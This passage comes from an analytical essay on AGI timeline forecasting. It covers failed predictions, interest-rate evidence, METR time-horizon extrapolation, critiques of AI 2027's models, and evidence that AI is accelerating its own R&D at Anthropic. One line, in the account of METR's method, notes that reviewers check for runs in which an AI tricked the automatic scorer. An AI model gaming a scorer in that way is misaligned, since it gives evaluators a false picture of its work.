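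The record of past forecasts does undermine trust in a confident date. If researchers say "about 20 years" in every decade, regardless of the state of the field, we learn almost nothing from hearing it again. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that people should be much less certain about any AI timeline, which means giving more weight to both early and late arrival. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues still list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

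The more cautious forecasts of recent years best fit the old pattern of predicting AGI about 20 years away. The AI Impacts date of 2047 was 24 years away when researchers gave it in 2023, and the LEAP experts' date of 2050 was 24 years away in 2026. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is far below the usual range. Legg's date of 2028 was 17 years away when he first gave it in 2011, but he has kept roughly to it as it has approached, instead of moving it to stay about 20 years away.

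### Predictions of the end of the world

People have been predicting the end of the world for much longer than they have been predicting AGI. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844. The radio evangelist Harold Camping predicted the end for May 21, 2011, and then for October 21 of that year. Secular warnings have failed as well. In 1960 the scientist and novelist C. P. Snow told American scientists that if the nuclear arms race continued, some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years, by accident, folly or madness.

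This list doesn't justify giving AI doom a base rate of zero, because survivors can only observe failed predictions of extinction. If prophets on each of 1,000 planets announce ten dooms, one after another, and each has a 10% chance of coming true, about 350 planets survive all ten. If prophets on another 1,000 planets also announce ten dooms but are always wrong, every planet survives. Survivors in both groups have seen ten predictions fail out of ten, so they can't tell from the record whether their prophets were worth listening to.

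A survivor might reply that they probably live on a planet in the safer group, because that group contains nearly three times as many surviving planets. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own existence can count as evidence in this way.

This removes one reason to dismiss a prediction of extinction but gives no reason to believe it, so it doesn't help Miller, whose method of calculating dates from the Book of Daniel would deserve no confidence even without a track record. Snow's warning deserved to be taken more seriously because he described how the disaster could happen. The Cuban missile crisis came two years later, and the absence of a nuclear explosion doesn't show that the danger was small. Warnings about AI also describe a mechanism, and people can test parts of it on existing systems.

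The survivorship problem applies only to extinction. People would still be around to notice a lesser disaster, and they might also notice a permanent loss of control that left them alive. If a group has repeatedly predicted smaller AI disasters that never happened, that is a reason to be somewhat skeptical when it predicts extinction.

### What interest rates imply

Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, so their expectations are another possible starting point. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that expecting world-changing AI soon should raise long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation). People who expect to be either far richer or dead in 20 years have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Because 30- to 50-year real rates were low, they concluded that either transformative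 AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

The academic version of the argument, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, considers AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year, or that causes human extinction. In the simplest textbook model, the real rate is roughly

ρ + δ + γg,

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Share prices are harder to read. Extinction risk lowers them, while fast growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount those profits.

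Chow and colleagues also offer evidence of the link. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. The periods overlap, however, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation. They found similar results using inflation forecasts from 89 countries.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited a 30-year real interest rate of 1.6% in May 2023 as evidence against AGI. By March 2026 the rate had risen to 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, according to Halperin in the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). It reached 3.02% in August, according to Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026). Halperin still considered the March rate within historical norms. He thinks the test rules out only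 the most extreme growth on a short horizon, and that a rise to 5% growth, which would be astounding by modern standards, would be hard to detect.

A rough calculation shows how much belief in extreme outcomes these rates could reflect. Suppose a T-year bond has probability q of becoming worthless to its holder before it matures, because everyone is dead or already has all they could want. Its price should fall by the fraction q, which adds about −ln(1 − q)/T to its yearly yield.

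| Chance of an extreme outcome before the bond matures | Added to 10-year yield | Added to 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

The 10-year bond is more useful for near-term AGI. Its U.S. real yield was 2.91% on December 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). If ordinary forces explained 1.5 points of that, the rest would leave room for a 13% chance of an extreme outcome within ten years. A 50% chance would require a yield near 7% even if the ordinary rate were zero. On this model, investors as a group don't think extinction or the end of scarcity is likely by 2036, but they could still give it a one-in-ten chance. They could also expect AGI but doubt it would lead to either extreme.

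Even this reading is uncertain, because other forces also affect interest rates. Halperin attributes much of the rise in rates since the pandemic to the fight against inflation, and says that borrowing to build data centers is probably raising them too. A Reuters columnist likewise suggests that bond markets may finally be responding to AI spending, with inflation from oil prices adding to the rise. In the other direction, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite Stephen Miran, then a Federal Reserve governor, who argued that tariffs and other fiscal policies were lowering the natural rate of interest.

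Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) criticizes the theory itself, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing". If much of the growth came as new products, such as a treatment that added decades of life, people might save more now to afford them. Uncertainty can also make people save more, which would hold rates down even as expected growth rises.

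*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) shows how large that effect could be. Five technology companies spent about $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and expected to spend roughly double that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter assume the companies expect at least to break even, calculate how much more productive AI must become, and arrive at expected long-term growth of about 7% a year. Yet in their model the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because the future becomes so much riskier. If they are right, interest rates can be modest even when investors expect a historic boom. The result depends on the companies having judged their investments sensibly, and telecommunications companies misjudged theirs in the boom of the late 1990s.

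*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates on which leading companies released major models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the simple theory, they should have risen on impressive releases if AI progress makes extreme outcomes more likely. The drop was concentrated around the 17 dates when Metaculus forecasts of AGI moved earlier. Around the other 13, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

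Under the simplest model, each release made investors expect slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi give several other possible explanations. For example, AI might shift wealth toward rich households, which save more of it, or improve the government's finances, making its debt safer. The sample is small enough that removing certain sets of two or three dates makes the result statistically insignificant.

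The result also depends on which releases are counted. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical proprietary release but rose by about the same amount around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The overall effect across both kinds was hard to distinguish from zero. Bond investors seem to react to AI, but it isn't clear what they believe about it.

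### What a base rate leaves out

The main criticism of using a base rate for AGI is that it ignores everything known about today's systems. Davidson's isolated observer doesn't know whether computers can play chess, let alone write software. Davidson lists this as a weakness of his method and grants that some people consider the missing evidence the most important. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. In December 2026, with AI doing hours of skilled programming at a stretch, the omission seems more likely to make them too low.

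The Riemann hypothesis shows how this can happen. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala remarked that its age hinted that it probably wasn't on the verge of a solution. They were right, and it stood for another 14 years. But at the start of 2026, Laplace's rule would have given it a chance of about 0.6% of falling that year, and in November a proof arrived with the help of AI. Anyone who had followed AI's progress in mathematics had good reason to go higher than 0.6%. (The example is a little unfair, since it is easy to pick a famous problem after someone has solved it. P versus NP, which Armstrong and Sotala mention in the same passage, is still open.)

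A base rate affects the final estimate even if, as Davidson intends, other evidence is used to revise it. Someone who begins at 1.3% for the next five years needs much stronger evidence to reach even odds than someone who begins at 6.6%. The two figures differ only because each person had a different view, before anyone had tried to build AGI, of how hard it would be.

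## How to extrapolate a trend in AI capability

Trend extrapolation uses evidence about AI progress that a base rate leaves out. A forecaster picks a measure of what AI can do, estimates how fast it has been rising, and calculates when it will reach a level that would count as AGI. The calculation is quick, and forecasters disagree mostly about which measure to use, what level to require, and whether past growth will continue.

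### Biological anchors

In 2020, AI systems did too little useful work for forecasters to plot a good trend in it, so they extrapolated computing power instead. The best-known attempt was Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used biology to guess how much computation training such a system would take. The lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 operations. The highest was all the computation animal nervous systems have performed during evolution, about 10^41. Cotra put most weight on figures in between, then estimated when someone could afford that much computation, with a median of about 2050.

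Two years later, Cotra moved her forecast to 2040. The report had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two or three years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the halving time for language models was closer to eight months. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts from compute-based models now center on the 2030s. But the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, and none of them measures what a system can do. Developers passed the lowest anchor years ago without producing AGI.

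### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures work instead of computation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version, which has five steps.

1. **Time people on a set of tasks.** The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. The suite has 228 tasks, with about four human attempts at a typical one, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of the tasks METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's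 figure.
2. **Give an AI system the same tasks.** METR runs each one six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the AI tricked the scorer.
3. **Fit a curve for each system.** If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, METR assumes that log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t). Each doubling of task length lowers the left-hand side, known as the log-odds, by the same amount, β.
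4. **Read off the horizons.** The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.
5. **Fit a line through the systems.** METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date. The slope gives the doubling time.

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a β of 0.6. Its chance of success is 65% on five-hour tasks and 35% on 20-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is about two hours. If the same curve held at very high success rates, its 99% horizon would be only three minutes. Whether an employer found the system capable or unreliable could therefore depend on how often they can tolerate failure. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

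The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, not the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

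### The latest horizons and doubling times

The 50% horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. When METR added the Mythos preview in May, with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The 80% horizon is therefore the better starting point for an extrapolation, since it is still well below that limit.

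The doubling time depends on the period measured. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that growth may have sped up to a doubling every four months in 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replaced their earlier figure of 5.5 months with medians of 4 and 4.5 months.

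*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and forecasts a return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning is that companies have rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, but can't keep expanding it so quickly once it takes up a large share of their computing budgets.

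### A worked extrapolation

Let h be the current horizon, H the required horizon and d the doubling time. The time needed to reach H is d × log₂(H/h). The horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 645 times longer, so reaching it takes 9.3 doublings. Reaching a work-month of 167 hours takes 5.7 doublings.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
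|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.7 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

Requiring AI to complete a year of work instead of a month makes the task 12 times longer, but delays the projected date by only 14 months if the doubling time is four months, and by 25 if it is seven. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the date by 17 months for the month-long task and by 28 for the year-long one. The doubling time matters somewhat more here than the required task length, and it matters more the further away the target is.

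All four dates fall before the end of 2031. Someone who thinks near-term AGI is unlikely must therefore expect the trend to slow, think AGI requires a time horizon much longer than a work-year, or doubt that the time horizon on software tasks is very informative about AGI.

Many of the experts LEAP surveyed seem to expect a slowdown. Their 2030 date for an eight-hour horizon implies a doubling every 18 to 23 months, far slower than anything in METR's data. If the horizon instead doubled every seven months from 3.1 hours, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

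### Which horizon would amount to AGI?

The figures of 167 and 2,000 hours are guesses about how long a task an AI would have to manage before it could replace a skilled worker, and neither comes from METR. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the task length he requires for automating a company's programming from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the predicted date forward by about six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) counts this uncertainty among the method's "huge weaknesses" and says it isn't clear that any finite horizon would be enough.

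One argument for a short requirement is that people rarely do a year's work as a single task. They divide it into pieces, check the results and revise the plan, so an AI that could do all of that over a month might be able to continue for a year. But a person learns a lot about an employer in a year, and much of the value of experienced staff comes from that knowledge. METR's human testers start without it. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and warns that even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do an experienced professional's working day.

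AGI also has to handle more than software. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon on some essential kind of office work were 100 times shorter than on software but grew at the same rate, it would reach any given length 6.6 doublings later. That is a delay of about two years if horizons double every four months, and almost four years if they double every seven.

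### Could growth be faster than exponential?

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while superexponential growth has a shrinking one. The timeline model behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a superexponential version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a physicist who blogs as titotal, made this a main target.

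Under that assumption, if the next doubling takes 4 months, the one after takes 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. The total can never exceed 40 months, so a curve starting in May 2026 reaches an infinite horizon by September 2029. It reaches a work-year in June 2028, a year earlier than ordinary exponential growth does. Even if the best AI in May 2026 could handle only one-second tasks, the curve would still reach a work-year in about mid-2029. The assumption is therefore an odd basis for extrapolating from today's abilities, since they hardly affect the predicted date.

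titotal argued that the modelers had given little justification for the curve and that it fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly. titotal also found places where the code didn't match the written description, and pointed out that a graph the team had shared did not show the curve its model used. Eli Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted that there were some mistakes and unclear explanations, promised to fix most of them, and awarded titotal a $500 bounty. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they challenged critics to produce a better model.

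The case for the curve was mainly conceptual. Going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can manage a month-long project has already learned to plan and to recover from mistakes. And if an AI could eventually beat people at tasks of any length, its horizon would be infinite, which a constant doubling time never produces. These are reasonable grounds for expecting growth to speed up at some point, but they don't establish when it will or support the 10% figure.

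titotal's criticism has held up fairly well. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues themselves wrote that disagreement about superexponential growth could lead to "vastly different predictions". They have since added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. They were surprised to find that all three gave similar dates for automated coding. This is mildly reassuring, though the same few people chose the inputs to all of them.

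The trend could also level off. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes that the trend is exponential. One alternative is an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. METR replies to this suggestion that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that small changes in early data can move the predicted ceiling enormously. Both points are fair, but together they mean the chart couldn't give much warning of a plateau.

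### How few long tasks there are

METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR has few very long tasks, and more of them have estimated human completion times instead of measured ones. Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally but still concluded that progress had beaten expectations. In January 2026, Cotra had forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, which by March already felt "much too conservative".

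Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), LessWrong member ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all off by as much as individual testers typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the starting value would move the dates in the table by only five to eight months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

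Nguyen and Fithian found that, for AI systems, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But leading systems passed through this easier range in the period between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may reflect the choice of tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, as an extrapolation requires. It is unknown whether this continues from 16 hours to 2,000 hours.

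METR has been adding harder tasks. In January 2026, it moved to a larger suite and re-estimated 14 of its 33 systems, and the results generally fell within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). A November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to its full title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

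### Clean tasks and messy work

Nearly all of METR's original tasks are "clean", meaning the instructions are complete, the work is self-contained and a computer can check the result. Such tasks suit current training methods, because reinforcement learning works best when software can check whether an attempt succeeded, as it often can in programming and mathematics. Much ordinary work can't be checked this way. A manager choosing which project to fund may not find out for years whether the choice was right, and will never see what the alternative would have produced.

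METR's first study found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and its later work found that scores fell substantially when reviewers judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. The November update tested judgment more directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from the research group Epoch AI, which gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of the six topped its general index of AI capability.

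In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap using data on how staff at two AI companies use AI in their own work. The data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and a Google document on its Gemini model. For September 2026, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

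The ratio of 133 probably exaggerates the gap. Naam converted the 26.7 hours from Epoch's index rather than taking it from a METR measurement, and it is almost nine times the 3.1 hours that METR had published less than four months before. With a four-month doubling time, 3.1 hours would have grown to about six, or 30 times OpenAI's figure. When Naam uses the same models on both sides of the comparison, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

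Some requests inside a company may also be impossible for anyone, or too vague to satisfy. If 15% of requests are like this, an AI must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For the invented system described earlier, that alone would cut the 80% horizon from two hours to 24 minutes. Naam discusses this objection, as well as the objection that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be far ahead of both companies.

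Even so, a gap of 30 or 40 times is large. Starting from 12 minutes in the autumn of 2026, a work-year is 13.3 doublings away. At one doubling every four months, that takes until early 2031; at one every seven, until mid-2034. The messier starting point pushes only the slower date well outside the near term. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. If that continues, the delay would be far longer. Four months of data from one company can't establish a slower trend, but the comparison is important because a difference in growth rates eventually matters more than a difference in starting points.

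### Do benchmarks measure what jobs require?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the broadest version of the skeptical case. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations have to change around it. Each stage can only go so fast, and high-stakes fields such as medicine move slowly for good reason.

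They also argue that benchmarks favor whatever is easy to test. An AI that does well on the bar exam knows a lot of law, but lawyers spend their days on other things, such as finding out what a client wants, that are hard to put into a standardized test. An AI's exam scores can therefore improve faster than its ability to do the job. In November 2026, Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks and said it was no surprise that models fell short on them.

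Part of this argument is about adoption, which can lag well behind capability, so someone could accept that part and still expect AGI by 2031. The part about measurement weakens a near-term forecast more, because it suggests that the horizon overstates what AI can do now. Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, so forecasters keep having to switch to new ones.

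Two kinds of evidence count against the strongest version of this claim. First, METR found similar exponential trends when it applied its method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer, although the horizons were different and much of the data was weaker. Second, customers pay for the work. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead point out that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion in February 2026, nine months after its release. That would be hard to explain if the skills were useful only for passing tests, but it is still compatible with AI doing small parts of many jobs and very few entire jobs.

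A high score can also mislead because small error rates compound over many steps. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time has only a 54% chance of getting 20 in a row right. But real work usually allows for corrections, and a model that finishes a three-hour programming task must already be catching many of its own mistakes.

A model's record on programming tasks could overstate how long it can work unsupervised on other tasks. Mistakes in software are unusually easy to notice, because a program that fails to run is a sign that something is wrong. A model that misreads a chart may get no such warning and continue with the wrong number.

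## How to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development

Extending a trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue much as before. The shortest timelines assume that AI will do more and more of the research that produces better AI, so each generation arrives sooner than the last. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) gives this as the reason for a sharp change of mind. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but now predicts AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

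AI already helps build AI, but this feedback loop doesn't necessarily speed up progress. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it might not, because each improvement could make the next one harder to find, and AI might not help enough to make up the difference. The paper's stronger condition is "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if a company hires nobody and buys no more chips.

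### How strong the loop must be

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that it has tripled each year. Research effort, meaning staff and the computing power for their experiments, has also roughly tripled each year. If a company stopped hiring and buying chips, AI would therefore have to triple the company's research effort every year to maintain the old pace, and more than triple it to speed up progress.

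On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, a tripling of efficiency is worth about seven points. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

r × e × c > 1,

where r is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, e is the proportional gain in research productivity from one ECI point, and c is the number of points gained per unit of growth in efficiency, measured in natural logarithms. With r at 1 and c at 6.5, e has to be at least 15%. From what engineers report about their own productivity, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that e has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6. At that strength, a one-off improvement of 10% leads to a further 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, adding up to about 25% before it fizzles out. Above 1, each round would be larger than the one before.

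They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, but was getting stronger and might soon become so. The inputs are too uncertain to support much more than that. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that number in the formula raises r to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the same 9% would already exceed it.

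### What could damp it

The formula already includes diminishing returns, because they lower r. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort, and earlier studies of software found the same.

A shortage of computing power could lower e, because researchers need computing to test their ideas. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a company can test only five ideas a day, it gains little from an AI that proposes 100 good ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily extra thinking can replace extra computing. In their main model the two substitute for each other well, so the loop could run on a fixed stock of chips. Their other model accounts for experiments on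 the largest systems needing more computing every year. In that model the two hardly substitute at all, so more AI researchers would achieve little without more chips. Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine from their data which model is right.

AI may also help with only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient. The total cost falls to 55%, a 1.8-fold improvement. Even eliminating the cost of that process would give only a twofold improvement. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until it is limited by the part that AI can't improve. A company can also get a temporary boost by giving its AI more computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Because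 a share can't exceed 100%, it can't keep growing at that rate for long.

Even if AI greatly speeds up its own development, the result could fall short of AGI. AI might become superb at the well-defined problems involved in training AI, such as making code run faster, without improving nearly as much at law or management.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not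 ask to try the models.

Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The published part of their argument uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
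| Other assumptions about the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look bigger than it was.

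METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that some of the apparent speed-up is an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the combined data a worse guide to Anthropic's real progress. Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. The public models alone could be explained by one big jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the newer internal models make that explanation hard to defend.

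Faster progress is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI scores began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, when AI could do very little research. That speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. So a good idea from human researchers can nearly double the pace of progress.

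METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the new speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because an idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

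Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Anthropic said it withheld details that could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where they relied on hidden evidence, so the redactions are no reason to dismiss its findings. But because of them, outsiders can't check the 80% figure, on which the forecasts below depend.

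The public figures can also differ from the private ones. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in a confidential version was just short of a doubling, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

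### From a speed-up to a date

Five days after METR published its estimate, Lifland and colleagues used it to forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They first isolated AI's contribution. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has sped up progress by about 1.7 times. (This treats the speed-up as a multiplier, with 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Taking 80% of the extra pace would give 1.8.) By that estimate, Anthropic was about five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

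They then used several methods to estimate when AI would replace human researchers.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI handles | Late 2027 |
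| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson that assumes the loop sustains itself | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, filtered to fit METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The last method uses the AI Futures Model, the group's main forecasting tool, which simulates many possible futures under different assumptions about factors such as research taste and the value of computing power. Lifland and colleagues left the model unchanged but discarded every simulated future in which AI's contribution in November 2026 didn't match METR's estimate. Half of the remaining futures reach a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027, within about three months of the forecast. This is earlier than most of the simple extrapolations because, in the model, automation speeds up further automation.

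The filter discards nearly all of the simulated futures. In August, even the version with Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November below 4%. A surprise that large might mean that the assumptions in the remaining futures are correct, or that the model itself is wrong in a way that no choice of assumptions can fix. Filtering can only adjust for the first possibility. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but came to no strong conclusions. They also found that requiring AI's contribution to have been 1.2 times in May 2026 made the forecast date later, because it implied slower growth since then.

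The methods agree partly because they share evidence. They rely mainly on METR's estimate or on data from inside Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff overrate their own productivity, or if METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates would be wrong for the same reason.

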